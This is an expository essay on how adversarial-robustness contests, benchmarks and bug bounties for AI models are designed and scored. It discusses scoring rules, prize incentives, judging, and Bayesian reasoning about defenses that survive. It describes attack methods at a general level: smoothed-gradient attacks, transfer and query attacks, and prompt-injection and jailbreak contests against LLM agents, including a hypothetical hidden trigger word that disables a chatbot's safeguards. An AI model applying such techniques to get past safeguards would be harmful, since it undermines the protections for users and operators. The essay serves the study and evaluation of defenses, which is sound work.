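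The 2018 final used 500 images. If attackers could fool defense C on 249 of them with invisible changes but needed a distance of 3 on the other 251, C's median distance would be 3. If they needed a distance of 2.9 on every image to fool defense D, D's median would be 2.9 and C would win, although an attacker limited to a distance of 1 could fool C on nearly half the images and D on none.

The organizers chose the median to reduce the effect of outliers. When an attack failed, they recorded the distance to a plain gray image, and a few such values could have inflated a mean. But a photograph that the model misclassified without any attack presumably counted as a distance of zero, so the median may also have hidden these mistakes. This would have favored adversarially trained models, which lose some accuracy on ordinary photographs.

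Accuracy at a fixed budget has the opposite bias, because it also counts mistakes the model makes without any attack. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, calculated both measures for eight CIFAR-10 models. Under one transfer attack with a budget of 8 out of 255, an undefended network kept 73.3% accuracy and the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues kept 70.0%. But the median change needed to fool the adversarially trained model was slightly larger, at 0.056 compared with 0.052. The undefended network had higher accuracy under attack because it started with more correct answers, 92.6% compared with 87.3%.

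Changing the perturbation budget can also reverse a ranking. In white-box tests, TRADES was more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' model at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Dong and colleagues therefore advised researchers to plot accuracy over a range of budgets.

### What attackers know, and when

The same benchmark shows how much a defense's measured robustness depends on the attacker's access. The table gives accuracy under a perturbation budget of 8/255. The random self-ensemble defense adds noise inside the network and averages several predictions.

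| Model | White-box attack | Transfer attack | Attack using confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0.0% | **73.3%** | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | **48.3%** | 70.0% | 65.5% |
| Random self-ensemble | 23.5% | 60.2% | **79.7%** |

A different model ranks first under each kind of access, but some of these leads are fragile. The random self-ensemble and the adversarially trained model both kept 48.6% accuracy against a stronger attack that also used confidence scores. The undefended network's lead is probably due partly to the choice of substitute model, because Dong and colleagues built the transfer attacks on TRADES, which is more similar to another adversarially trained network than to an undefended one.

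The 2017 competition's transfer-only rule likewise favored TSAIL's denoiser, which gave no protection once Athalye and Carlini had its weights.

The timing of submissions matters as well as attackers' access. In 2017, teams had to submit attacks and defenses by the same deadline, so nobody could design an attack for a finished defense. This helps any defense with an unfamiliar design. For example, k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the network's output jump, so the gradient is useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image, which cut accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. An attacker who had never seen the defense would have had little reason to smooth the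 gradient. Tramèr and colleagues also found that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defenses.

The 2020 malware contest let attackers go last and revise their files until the contest ended, which is how the winning team eventually got past PEberus. Nasr and colleagues also let attackers go last when they tested language-model defenses.

### Query limits, randomness and memory

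Tight limits on attackers favor defenses that only slow them down. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested CIFAR-10 models with the Square Attack, which makes random changes to an image and keeps those that lower the model's confidence in the right answer. The paper's own defense, also called PubDef, was trained to resist transfer attacks.

| Model | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 1,000 queries, with random noise added by the defender |
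|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 36.6% | 0.2% | 66.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.9% | 67.3% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | 55.2% | 8.8% | 79.8% |

Even the undefended network seems somewhat robust when an attack is limited to 100 queries. Carlini and colleagues wrote that black-box attacks sometimes need more than 100,000 queries. They also saw few realistic situations in which an attacker could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

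In the last column, adversarial training is far ahead of PubDef without noise. With noise, PubDef is slightly ahead, and the undefended network does almost as well as adversarial training did without noise. The NeurIPS 2018 contest's ban on randomness may therefore have helped adversarial training.

The ban on randomness is reasonable because an attacker with the weights can average over the noise, as Athalye and colleagues did with random resizing. But a company may add fresh noise to a real system, and Carlini and colleagues accepted that a defender may keep this noise secret if the attacker knows how the defender generates it. A contest without randomness therefore tests the underlying model better than it tests a complete service.

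Contest rules also determine whether a defense can remember earlier inputs. The 2018 contest banned such memory, while the 2020 malware contest allowed it. PEberus stored every file it had classified as malicious and rejected new files whose bytes had a similar statistical profile. Its developers considered storing harmless-looking files too, which would have helped them notice someone sending many slight variations of a file. They decided against it because the organizers might resubmit the same harmless files to check for false alarms, and a false-alarm rate above 1% meant disqualification.

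Remembering past queries helps a defense most against attackers who need many of them. The team that beat PEberus needed few queries because it had first tested its files on its own models, so the defense's memory probably did little to stop it.

### Fixed attacks and public leaderboards

A defender who knows the attacks in advance can prepare for them without making the model robust. The organizers of the bird-or-bicycle warm-up demonstrated this problem in their own contest with a three-line entry. The NeurIPS 2018 contest partly avoided it by re-ranking entries, so a defense that had done well only against July's attacks could lose its place. But each side's scores depended on which opponents were in the top five, so the organizers held a separate final.

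Public leaderboards also favor teams that submit often. In 2018, teams could submit new entries every day, and the live leaderboard used the same 200 images throughout. On 200 images, a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If a team submitted 20 equally good models with unrelated errors, the highest score would on average be 6.6 points too high by luck alone. The organizers reduced this advantage by using different secret images for each re-ranking and for the final.

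An attack's success rate can also vary from run to run. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's one-step attack 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Differences of a few points between defenses in such a comparison may be due to chance.

### When a restricted attacker is realistic

A contest that withholds the weights may reflect real attacks better than one that publishes them. Brendel and colleagues wrote that giving attackers gradients is not a realistic security scenario. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders are not supposed to query. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade such a system.

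That is weak evidence that such attackers don't exist, since a victim may never learn how an attacker found a working input. Attackers may not need gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients would run much the same search, but by trying random changes and keeping the best.

PubDef is the strongest case for assuming a restricted attacker. Sitawarin and colleagues assumed that an attacker would build adversarial examples on public models, without training a model or querying the target many times. They trained PubDef against one type of attack on four public networks and tested it against 264 combinations of network and attack. Against the most effective combination, PubDef was 88.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.8% for adversarial training. On ordinary images, the figures were 96.1% and 85.3%.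 A white-box attack reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%.

Whether PubDef or adversarial training is better depends partly on how common attacks are. Suppose attackers have the weights, and adversarial training keeps 50% accuracy against them while PubDef keeps none. PubDef would still make fewer mistakes overall unless more than about 18% of all inputs were attacks. However, this calculation counts all mistakes equally, and a mistake chosen by an attacker may be much worse than an ordinary one.

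A restricted contest is a fair test for a system with the same restrictions, but those restrictions may not last. Sitawarin and colleagues pointed out that attackers can extract the weights from software on users' devices, and that a well-funded attacker could train a private substitute. Robustness to white-box attacks also covers black-box attacks within the same budget, but the reverse isn't true. A white-box contest is therefore the safer choice when nobody knows how much access attackers will have to a model.

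### Contests and standing benchmarks

A standing benchmark gives every defense the same test and has no closing date. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, noted that the contests of 2017 and 2018 could find only the best defenses of their time. Their benchmark runs AutoAttack's four attacks in sequence, and each attack tries only the images on which the earlier ones failed. This applies the strict rule, which scores a defense on the worst attack for each image.

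RobustBench excludes defenses that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimization procedure for each image, so that it can use one test for all entries. Croce and colleagues argued that such defenses mostly make attacks harder without improving robustness much, and that no standard test evaluates them reliably. They acknowledged that the exclusions, which in practice leave mainly adversarially trained models, could bias the leaderboard.

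A fixed test can still overestimate the robustness of the models it accepts. For one model, AutoAttack's black-box attack lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the white-box attacks had finished, a sign of gradient masking. The model's final accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.5%, but running the black-box attack 30 times instead of once lowered it to 7.4%. The model appears to use k-Winners-Take-All. Tramèr and colleagues wrote an attack for that method and reduced its accuracy to 0.16%, though perhaps on a different network.

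RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, but it depends on researchers to carry them out. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on such results, and Croce and colleagues found that researchers did not submit them often enough. Researchers have also tested attacks so often on two models, TRADES and the one by Mądry and colleagues, that some attacks may now fit those models especially well. A new defense that few people have studied can look better in comparison. Contests can direct attackers to such defenses, and benchmarks can keep testing them after the contest ends.

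| Rule | Defenses it favors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attacks | Those that stop most attacks but fail badly against a few | NIPS 2017 |
| Worst attack for each image | Those that different attacks beat on the same images | CAAD 2018 |
| Median of the smallest change | Those that are very robust on just over half the images | NeurIPS 2018 |
| Accuracy at one fixed budget | Those trained for that budget, or very accurate without an attack | CIFAR10 challenge |
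| Same deadline for attacks and defenses | Unfamiliar designs | NIPS 2017 |
| Attackers go last | Those that still work once attackers have studied them | 2020 malware contest |
| No access to the defense | Image cleaning and random resizing | NIPS 2017 |
| Full access to the weights | Adversarial training | CIFAR10 challenge, second phase |
| Few queries or little computing time | Those that slow the search for adversarial examples | NeurIPS 2018 |
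| No randomness | Adversarial training | NeurIPS 2018 |
| Memory allowed | Detectors that recognize near-copies | 2020 malware contest |
| Fixed, known attacks | Those tuned to these attacks | Bird-or-bicycle warm-up |
| Opponents replaced during the contest | Those that also resist new attacks | NeurIPS 2018 |
| Many entries scored on the same images | Lucky versions from teams that submit often | NeurIPS 2018 live leaderboard |

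## How should attackers be rewarded, and what counts as a break?

The best way to reward attackers depends on what the organizers want to learn. One large prize for the first break gives skilled people the best reason to attack a defense that looks strong. Many small payments produce more attacks, but mostly on weaker targets. A break is better evidence if it works repeatedly and someone other than the attacker can check it.

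### The attacker's decision

An attacker who cares only about money should enter a contest if

p × V > c

where *p* is the chance of winning, V is the prize and *c* is the cost of trying. An attack that takes 100 hours, valued at $50 an hour, costs $5,000. With a 10% chance of being first, the prize has to exceed $50,000 to be worth the effort.

Few contests pay one person that much. Gray Swan's spring 2025 agent contest had a prize pool of $171,800 and almost 2,000 participants. The average was about $86 each, less than two hours' pay at that rate. Most participants must have been too optimistic about winning or had other reasons to enter, such as curiosity, reputation or the fast-tracked job interviews offered to the top ten.

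The chance of winning also falls as more people enter. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models a group of people who each know their own search cost and decide whether to look for a flaw. Every searcher is equally likely to find it, and one finder, chosen at random, gets the prize. In this model, even an unlimited crowd may miss the flaw unless some people are willing to search without a reward. Inviting more people can even lower the chance that anyone finds it, because the added competition discourages others from searching.

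A follow-up by Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, gives a formula for very large crowds. If a flaw certainly exists, the expected number of searchers κ satisfies

κ × c = V × (1 − e^(−qκ))

where *c* is now the lowest cost that anyone in the crowd has. The left side is what the searchers spend in total, and the right side is what the organizer expects to pay out. If *c* is $5,000 and *q* is 10%, nobody gains by searching for a prize of $50,000 or less. For $100,000, about 16 people search, and there is still a 20% chance that none of them finds the flaw, however many people the organizer invites.

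The follow-up paper suggests planting an artificial flaw with its own prize. If the organizer puts the whole $50,000 on a planted flaw that every searcher will find, about ten people search, and the chance that at least one of them also finds the real flaw rises from zero to 63%. The model assumes that a single search covers every flaw, but real attackers might stop once they find the planted one. Planting a flaw helps most when the budget is small or when the real flaws matter a lot to the organizer.

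*Crowdsearch* also found that, for a given budget, a winner-takes-all prize gives the best chance that somebody finds the flaw. Such a prize suits a contest meant to show whether anyone can break a defense, but not one meant to collect many different attacks.

### The bird-or-bicycle prize scheme

The organizers of the bird-or-bicycle contest planned to pay both attackers and defenders. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, their proposal, reserved half the prize pool for the first defense to survive 90 days and allowed smaller prizes for surviving shorter periods. The 90 days would begin only once somebody had *staked* the defense by offering a small cash prize for breaking it. Every few weeks, a review board would stake the entries it thought had a chance of winning. The other defenses would also be public, but attackers would earn only honor for breaking them.

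Attackers would share the other half of the pool. Each Friday night the organizers would collect the week's images, publish them and send them to human judges. A team that broke a previously unbroken defense would win the small prize for that defense, and teams that broke the same defense in the same week would split the prize. Defenders could appeal to the review board if they thought an image was ambiguous. Before paying the main prize, the board would re-examine every image the judges had rejected. If several defenses staked together survived, they would share the main prize.

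A team could also stake its own defense by paying the attackers' prize in advance. If the defense survived, the team would get its money back along with the main prize. With a stake *s*, a prize P and a chance of survival *p*, this pays on average if

p × P > (1 − p) × s, or p > s / (P + s)

With a $1,000 stake and a $50,000 prize, entering is worthwhile for any team that gives its defense more than about a 2% chance of succeeding, so the stake would screen out very few weak entries. To discourage teams that give themselves less than an even chance, the stake would have to equal the prize, and few academic teams could afford that. Even a high stake would not deter developers who overestimate their defenses, as many have.

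Self-staking would have been more useful as a way to pay attackers, since the organizers did not expect they could stake every defense themselves. But $1,000 is a small reward for a hard attack. An attacker who values their time at $50 an hour and has a 10% chance of success can justify only two hours of work. Weak defenses would probably be broken quickly, but a strong one might win $50,000 partly because attackers had little reason to try.

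The scheme also rewarded defenses for abstaining on anything unusual, because once a defense had qualified, further answers could lose it the prize but not improve its chances of winning. The organizers could have fixed this by basing the prize on how many new pictures the defense answered correctly. The main contest apparently never opened, so nobody knows how the scheme would have worked in practice.

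### Waiting for a larger payout

Organizers could make hard targets more attractive by raising the bounty for as long as a defense stays unbroken. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes such a scheme for software flaws, in which the reward grows steadily and only the first person to report a flaw is paid. However, attackers may find a flaw and then wait to report it. If the reward is $10,000 and rises by $100 a day, an attacker gains on average by waiting another day if the chance that someone else reports the flaw that day is below about 1%. Competition discourages waiting, but the hardest targets, where a rising reward is most useful, have the least competition.

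Annual contests create the same problem. Until 2015, Google held a one-day event called Pwnium for attacks on its Chrome software. Willis (2015) explained in *Pwnium V* that anyone who found a serious attack would probably save it for the event. Users would remain at risk until then, and the finder might lose the reward if somebody else reported the same flaw first. Google therefore began accepting such attacks all year, with a top reward of $50,000.

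The bird-or-bicycle scheme had a similar weakness. Someone who knew how to break an unstaked defense had a reason to say nothing until it was staked.

Other organizers have rewarded speed. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, automated systems found and fixed flaws in open-source software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that an immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half.

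### Penalties for failed attempts

The 2020 malware contest broke ties in favor of whoever had used fewer queries. CUJO AI reported that contestants then submitted their files much more slowly and seemed cautious. That was an organizer's impression, and the contest had changed in other ways since 2019, but one would expect contestants to be more careful if each query could lose them first place.

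The tie-break makes a contest more like a real attack, where every failed attempt may alert the victim. But if contestants try fewer files, a defense that survives has passed a weaker test. The rule also favors people who can practice in private. CUJO AI advised the next year's attackers to enter the defense track as well, because this improved their chances.

A competition can also break ties by the share of submissions that succeed. In GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile industry's trade association, someone with 10 successes from 12 submissions would rank above someone with 10 from 40.

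DARPA's penalty was milder. Zhang and colleagues report that a system lost almost nothing if 90% of its submissions for a piece of software were right, 6% of its points if half were right, and 13% if 40% were right. These figures fit a penalty of (1 − accuracy)⁴, which would reach 41% at an accuracy of 20%. This rule discourages wholesale guessing without making people fear a few mistakes, so it seems better suited to a contest that aims to find as many flaws as possible.

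### Leaderboards, first breaks and payment per flaw

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* page sets out how the spring 2025 contest divided its money.

| Prize | Amount | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | People who broke the most combinations of model and target behavior |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Everyone, in proportion to their number of breaks |
| First-break bounties | $25,800 | $300 to the first person to break a model on all of a wave's behaviors |
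| Over-refusals | $10,000 | $500 each to the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 each to the first 50 new users to achieve a break |

According to Gray Swan, the top five attackers on the leaderboard all finished with 924 breaks, presumably the maximum, so speed decided their order. The fourth-placed contestant earned more overall ($9,262) than the winner ($7,332), and the top ten together received about 31% of the prize money. All the prizes were offered at the same time, so the results don't show which of them attracted the most useful attacks.

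Individual breaks earned very little. The rules gave an example in which 3,000 breaks would earn $5 each, but participants achieved about 62,000 over the month, so the typical payment from the shared pools was probably closer to $1. Such small payments reward applying a known trick to many targets more than working for weeks on a difficult target. The $50 payments for single jailbreaks at DEF CON in 2024 had the same effect.

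The prize for over-refusals gives attackers a reason to look for inputs that a defense wrongly refuses. Such a prize would have been useful in the bird-or-bicycle scheme, where a defense could do well by refusing to answer.

The best evidence on the effect of larger payments comes from software. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, all at Google, 2025) compared the flaws reported in the 18 months before the change with those reported in the six months from July. The monthly total rose by about 37%, but a test for a sudden jump in July was inconclusive. For the most sensitive products, the same test found a jump of 2.3 flaws a month. Two Google programs with unchanged rewards showed no significant increase in any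 type of flaw.

Wang and colleagues also calculated elasticities, which divide the percentage change in the number of flaws by the percentage change in the average payment.

| Type of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Change in average payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of exceptional merit | 1.50 | 4.67 | +157% | 1.34 |
| Flaws of high or critical severity | 9.88 | 15.33 | +230% | 0.24 |

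Exceptional reports increased faster than the payments for them, while severe flaws increased much more slowly. The numbers are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the elasticity of exceptional reports with respect to payment is 0.36 to 5.39.

The higher rewards did not bring in more newcomers, but a few of the new researchers were unusually productive, and experienced ones found more of the valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants are hobbyists or users who happen to notice a flaw, and that a higher reward hardly affects them. Professionals, who choose where to spend their time, respond much more. Another change in the same months might also explain the results, but this explanation fits the entry calculation and supports large prizes for hard targets.

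### Rules about AI assistance

Cheap AI tools have made payment schemes harder to run. Wang and colleagues note that many worthless AI-written reports greatly increased the work of bug-bounty reviewers in 2025. Gray Swan required its contestants to write every attack by hand. Such rules need enforcement. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes a hacking contest called RitzSec. After the contest, its organizers banned about a hundred teams for breaking its limits on AI. The paper compares what a cheater could gain with the chance of being caught multiplied by the consequences, so by its reasoning larger prizes require stricter checks.

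A ban on automation makes the competition fairer, but real attackers can use any tool, so a defense that survives handmade attacks may still fail against automated ones.

### Who decides whether a break is valid

A contest's judges can reject a valid break or accept an invalid one, and the number of judges who must agree affects which mistake is more common. Suppose each of three judges independently has a 5% chance of doubting a valid break. If all three must approve it, as in the bird-or-bicycle proposal, they will reject 14% of valid breaks. If two of the three are enough, as in GSMA's contest, they will reject only 0.7%. But if each judge also has a 5% chance of approving an invalid break, they will accept 0.7% of invalid breaks under the two-of-three rule and almost none under the unanimous rule.

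Requiring the judges to be unanimous was sensible for the bird-or-bicycle contest. A single wrongly accepted picture would have ended a defense's 90-day run, whereas an attacker whose picture the judges had rejected could upload a similar one.

Gray Swan's contest had too many attempts for human judges, so automated judges graded them and people ruled only on appeals. If an appeal succeeded, the original submission time counted, so contestants did not lose a first-break bounty because of a grading error. But they had little reason to appeal when a judge wrongly accepted their attack, so these errors probably inflated the number of breaks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that the organizers filtered the attacks with a stricter automated judge when they later turned them into a benchmark.

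Dziemian and colleagues used a program wherever they could, in 39 of their 41 scenarios, to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In 34, a language model also scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack, and every score had to exceed 7 for the attack to count as a break. The organizers chose this threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. A different threshold would have changed the number of breaks but not the number of harmful actions.

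A language model's answers vary, so an attack that works once may not work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although the rerun success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models. Another Gray Swan contest required an attack to succeed in several test cases, and only about 7% of submissions passed. An attack that works half the time would pass all five of five independent tests about 3% of the time. Requiring several successes identifies reliable attacks, but it understates the danger where an attacker can try again and needs only one success.

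Organizers must also decide when two breaks count as the same. In its software program, Google merges reports that have the same underlying cause. This is harder to do for a language model, because nobody can point to a faulty line of code. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so an attack that differed from another by one character counted as new. Gray Swan's 2025 rules gave each person one point per model and behavior. This stopped people from collecting points for small variations of an attack on the same target, but they could still use the same trick to score against every other model.

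### Publishing attacks or keeping them secret

The bird-or-bicycle organizers planned to publish every image with each judge's answers under an anonymous number. Anyone could then have checked whether a break was fair, and defenders could have learned from it. Disclosure helped in the 2020 malware contest, whose organizers discovered their grading fault only because the rules required winners to explain their methods.

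Contests against language models usually involve more secrecy, because a working attack on a commercial agent could be used against its customers the same day, whereas a picture that fools a bird classifier is harmless. Gray Swan prohibited contestants from sharing their attacks until 30 days after the 2025 contest, which also stopped them from copying one another. The organizers planned to keep the resulting benchmark as a private leaderboard to prevent misuse and to stop developers from fitting their models to known attacks.

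Secrecy is a less convincing protection against overfitting, because the sponsors see the attacks anyway. Gray Swan gave its partner labs the full set of attacks from the spring 2025 contest to test their next models. A lab could also train on those attacks, and its next model might then score well on the private benchmark without resisting new attacks any better. Dziemian and colleagues gave each lab only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and shared the full set only with the UK and US government institutes.

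Secrecy is most justified while an attack still works on a product that people use, and less so once the developer has retired the model. Organizers have little reason to withhold grading rules, the number of appeals or the share of breaks that worked when repeated, since none of these would help an attacker. They can also publish some attacks. Dziemian and colleagues released their test environment and 95 attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen but none of the closed models, and offered to run the full benchmark for other researchers.

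## What does it prove when nobody breaks a defense?

An unbroken defense proves only that nobody reported a successful attack. How much this should raise confidence depends on how likely the contestants were to find a break if one existed, which organizers have rarely tried to measure. If 90% of defenses are breakable and contestants would find an existing break 80% of the time, a defense that survives still has about a 64% chance of being breakable.

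### Schneier's case against cracking contests

The best-known argument against such contests dates from the 1990s, when companies often offered a prize to anyone who could break their encryption or firewall, then treated an unclaimed prize as proof of security. Schneier (1998), writing in the cryptography newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, called contests "a terrible way to demonstrate security."

One complaint about cipher-breaking contests was that the rules were unfair to attackers. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything except the key, and they treat even a theoretical weakness as a valid finding. Companies running contests, however, often hid the algorithm, handed out one encrypted file and accepted only the recovered text. The designers of the FEAL cipher held a contest of this kind in the mid-1980s, and nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly, by several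 methods. Similarly, TSAIL's denoiser won the 2017 NIPS competition but failed completely once attackers had its weights.

Schneier also objected that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each work for 100 hours, they may have done 1,000 hours of analysis, or they may all have tried the same attacks. They also may not be competent.

The prizes were also too small. At $125 an hour, $10,000 pays for two weeks of an analyst's work, which Schneier thought was not enough time even to work through the code. A $100,000 prize pays for 20 weeks, still too little time for a thorough job, and the analyst may find nothing, lose to someone faster or never be paid. Skilled people do better with paid work or research they can publish.

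A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), added that some people who can break a product will not report the break, because they can gain more by waiting until the product ships. Schneier had made a similar point with the example of a burglar who gets into a house, looks around and decides to come back when it holds something worth more than the prize.

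### When a contest is worth holding

Schneier allowed some exceptions, including the RSA factoring challenge and the competition to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). His own company offered $10,000 for the best criticism of its Twofish cipher. It published the whole algorithm and did not specify what a winning result had to be.

Organizers of machine-learning contests can meet the fairness objection by publishing the code and weights, as the MNIST challenge did in its second phase. The open-ended Twofish rule is harder to copy, because an attacker who may change an image in any way always wins. Organizers can still reward partial breaks and report them separately. To answer the objection about uncontrolled analysis, they need a record of the contestants' work and some test of their ability.

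A small prize can be enough if contestants have another reason to enter. Schneier thought the RSA challenge worked because researchers already wanted to factor large numbers. Publication is a weaker incentive in machine learning. *AutoAdvExBench* observes that academics usually don't consider breaking a single defense a research contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight to thirteen at once. A prize can therefore draw attention to a defense that would otherwise have to wait for such a paper.

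Hoarding is mainly a problem for products in use, where an attack may be worth more than the prize.

Schneier preferred years or decades of public analysis to contests. That suits a cipher that will remain in use for a long time, but developers of language models may replace a safeguard within months. A contest can at least concentrate some analysis into the time available. A break that someone can verify is informative even if the contest is badly run. Most of Schneier's objections concern what to conclude when there is no break.

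### How survival changes the odds

Suppose contestants attack 100 defenses, 90 of which can be broken within the rules. If contestants find a break 80% of the time when one exists, they break 72 defenses and miss 18. The 28 survivors are those 18 and the 10 sound defenses, so 64% of the survivors are breakable. If contestants find a break only 30% of the time, they miss 63, and 86% of the 73 survivors are breakable.

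Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

P(breakable | no break found) = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)]

Here *b* is the share of defenses that can be broken and *d* is the detection probability, the chance that contestants find a break if one exists. The formula assumes that judges never accept a false break.

| Detection probability | Still breakable, if 90% were at the start | Still breakable, if 50% were at the start |
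|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 50% |
| 30% | 86% | 41% |
| 80% | 64% | 17% |
| 95% | 31% | 5% |
| 99% | 8% | 1% |

With a starting share of 90%, the detection probability has to exceed 89% before a surviving defense is more likely sound than breakable.

A starting share of 90% breakable is not too pessimistic for newly published defenses. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined, which they had not picked for being easy to break. They counted a defense as circumvented if they reduced its accuracy well below the published figure, and they did not claim that all the underlying ideas were worthless. In contests that measure robust accuracy, "breakable" can similarly mean that the true accuracy is far below the measured one.

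### Estimating the detection probability

Organizers could estimate the detection probability by planting weaknesses. They would enter ten extra defenses, each with a deliberate flaw, without telling contestants which ones these were. If contestants broke eight, the estimate would be 80%. Ten is a small sample, however, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. With a starting share of 90%, the chance that a surviving defense is breakable could then be anywhere from 18% to 83%. (Gersbach and colleagues proposed planting flaws for another purpose, to attract more searchers.)

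The planted flaws also have to be as hard to find as real ones. *AutoAdvExBench* tested AI agents on 51 implementations of defenses from research papers and on 24 that Google had rewritten for a self-study course to make them easy to analyze. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the research ones. Someone who estimated the agent's detection rate from the course versions would conclude that surviving its attack lowers the chance that a defense has a weakness from 90% to 69%. At the 13% rate, that chance falls only to 89%. Some of the research defenses may have been sound, so 13% is probably a little too low, but that would not account for such a large gap.

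Organizers can enter a defense that someone has already broken, which is easier than inventing a flaw and guarantees a real weakness. But contestants may look up the published attack, so the organizers would have to disguise the defense. Known flaws are also probably easier to find than unknown ones, since someone has already found them. A detection probability estimated this way will therefore tend to be too high.

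Nasr and colleagues' comparison of human attackers with a search program served as an unplanned control. People broke all 29 shared scenarios and the program broke only 69%, so a developer who relied on the program alone would have missed the weakness in nearly a third of them. At that detection rate, if a defense had a 90% chance of having a weakness before the test, it would still have about a 74% chance after surviving the program.

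Records of the contestants' work help show whether a control result applies to the real defense. Total hours are a poor measure by themselves and can be uncertain, as they were for Anthropic's 2024 bounty. Nasr and colleagues warned that inexperienced people, or people submitting the same thing repeatedly, may account for most attempts in an open contest. Organizers should therefore record hours by skill level. They should also list the methods that failed, since Tramèr and colleagues complained that attack papers usually describe only the attack that succeeded. This list would show whether 1,000 hours went into many ideas or one, and where the next attacker should start.

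### Why a long list of failures is weak evidence

Statisticians have a shortcut, called the rule of three, for experiments in which something never happens. If each of *n* independent trials has the same chance *p* of success, the largest *p* that would still produce no successes 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 failures, one could say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most 0.1%. It would be tempting to apply this to a contest with 3,000 failed attacks.

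Contestants copy each other and try small variations on their own ideas, so their attempts aren't independent. Suppose ten people each have one idea and submit 100 versions of it, and every attempt fails. If all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, there have been ten trials instead of 1,000, and the upper bound on the success rate is about 26% instead of 0.3%. Programs that search for attacks have the same problem. Nasr and colleagues found that their program usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and they expected several fresh starts to help more than a longer run.

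Even if attempts were independent, the rule of three would bound only the chance that the next attempt by someone like the previous contestants succeeds. Worst-case risk depends on the best attack that anyone could find. If a chatbot drops its safeguards whenever a message contains one particular nonsense word, a million people could fail to guess the word, which would put the success rate per attempt below 3 in a million. But someone who learned the word would succeed every time and could tell everyone else. The rule is still useful for estimating how often ordinary users will trigger a failure by accident, if the test conversations are a fair sample of theirs.

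### What a certified bound covers

A certified bound avoids the detection problem because it is a proof about every permitted input. The linear classifier from the start, with 784 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and a score of +0.5, provides a simple example. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the lowest score an attacker can reach is

0.5 − ε × (784 × 0.01) = 0.5 − 7.84ε

With ε at 0.06, the lowest score is about +0.03, so the label can't change. This holds for every attack, including those not yet invented, so a contest could add nothing. With ε at 0.07, the lowest score is about −0.05, so an adversarial example exists.

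A program can calculate the range of values that each unit in a neural network's first layer could take when the pixels vary within the budget. It then uses these ranges to calculate ranges for the next layer, and so on. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is still above the highest possible score for every other label, the image is certified. The ranges are usually too wide because the calculation ignores how units vary together. The program may therefore fail to certify a safe image, but it will never certify an unsafe one.

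The guarantee applies only to changes within the budget, so a certificate for changes of up to 0.06 per pixel does not cover changes of 0.07, a rotated photograph or a few pixels that flip from black to white. The certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same. That does not help when a permitted change turns one digit into another, which Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found can happen on MNIST.

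Certification makes ordinary statistics valid again. If a program certifies 870 of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, it would probably certify close to 87% of similar photographs. This estimate works because the photographs are a random sample and the proof covers every change the attacker is allowed to make. It doesn't apply when the attacker can also choose the photograph, because they can pick one from the uncertified 13%.

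Chatbots have no close equivalent of a proof that a defense withstands every change to an input up to a set size, because text has no natural limit to use. Some agent defenses offer a different kind of guarantee by having the model plan all its actions before it reads any outside material. Nasr and colleagues did not test these "plan-then-execute" defenses because an injected instruction could not change the plan, so attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. But an agent often has to read outside material, such as an email, before it can decide what to do, so these defenses suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful.

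### The RSA factoring challenge

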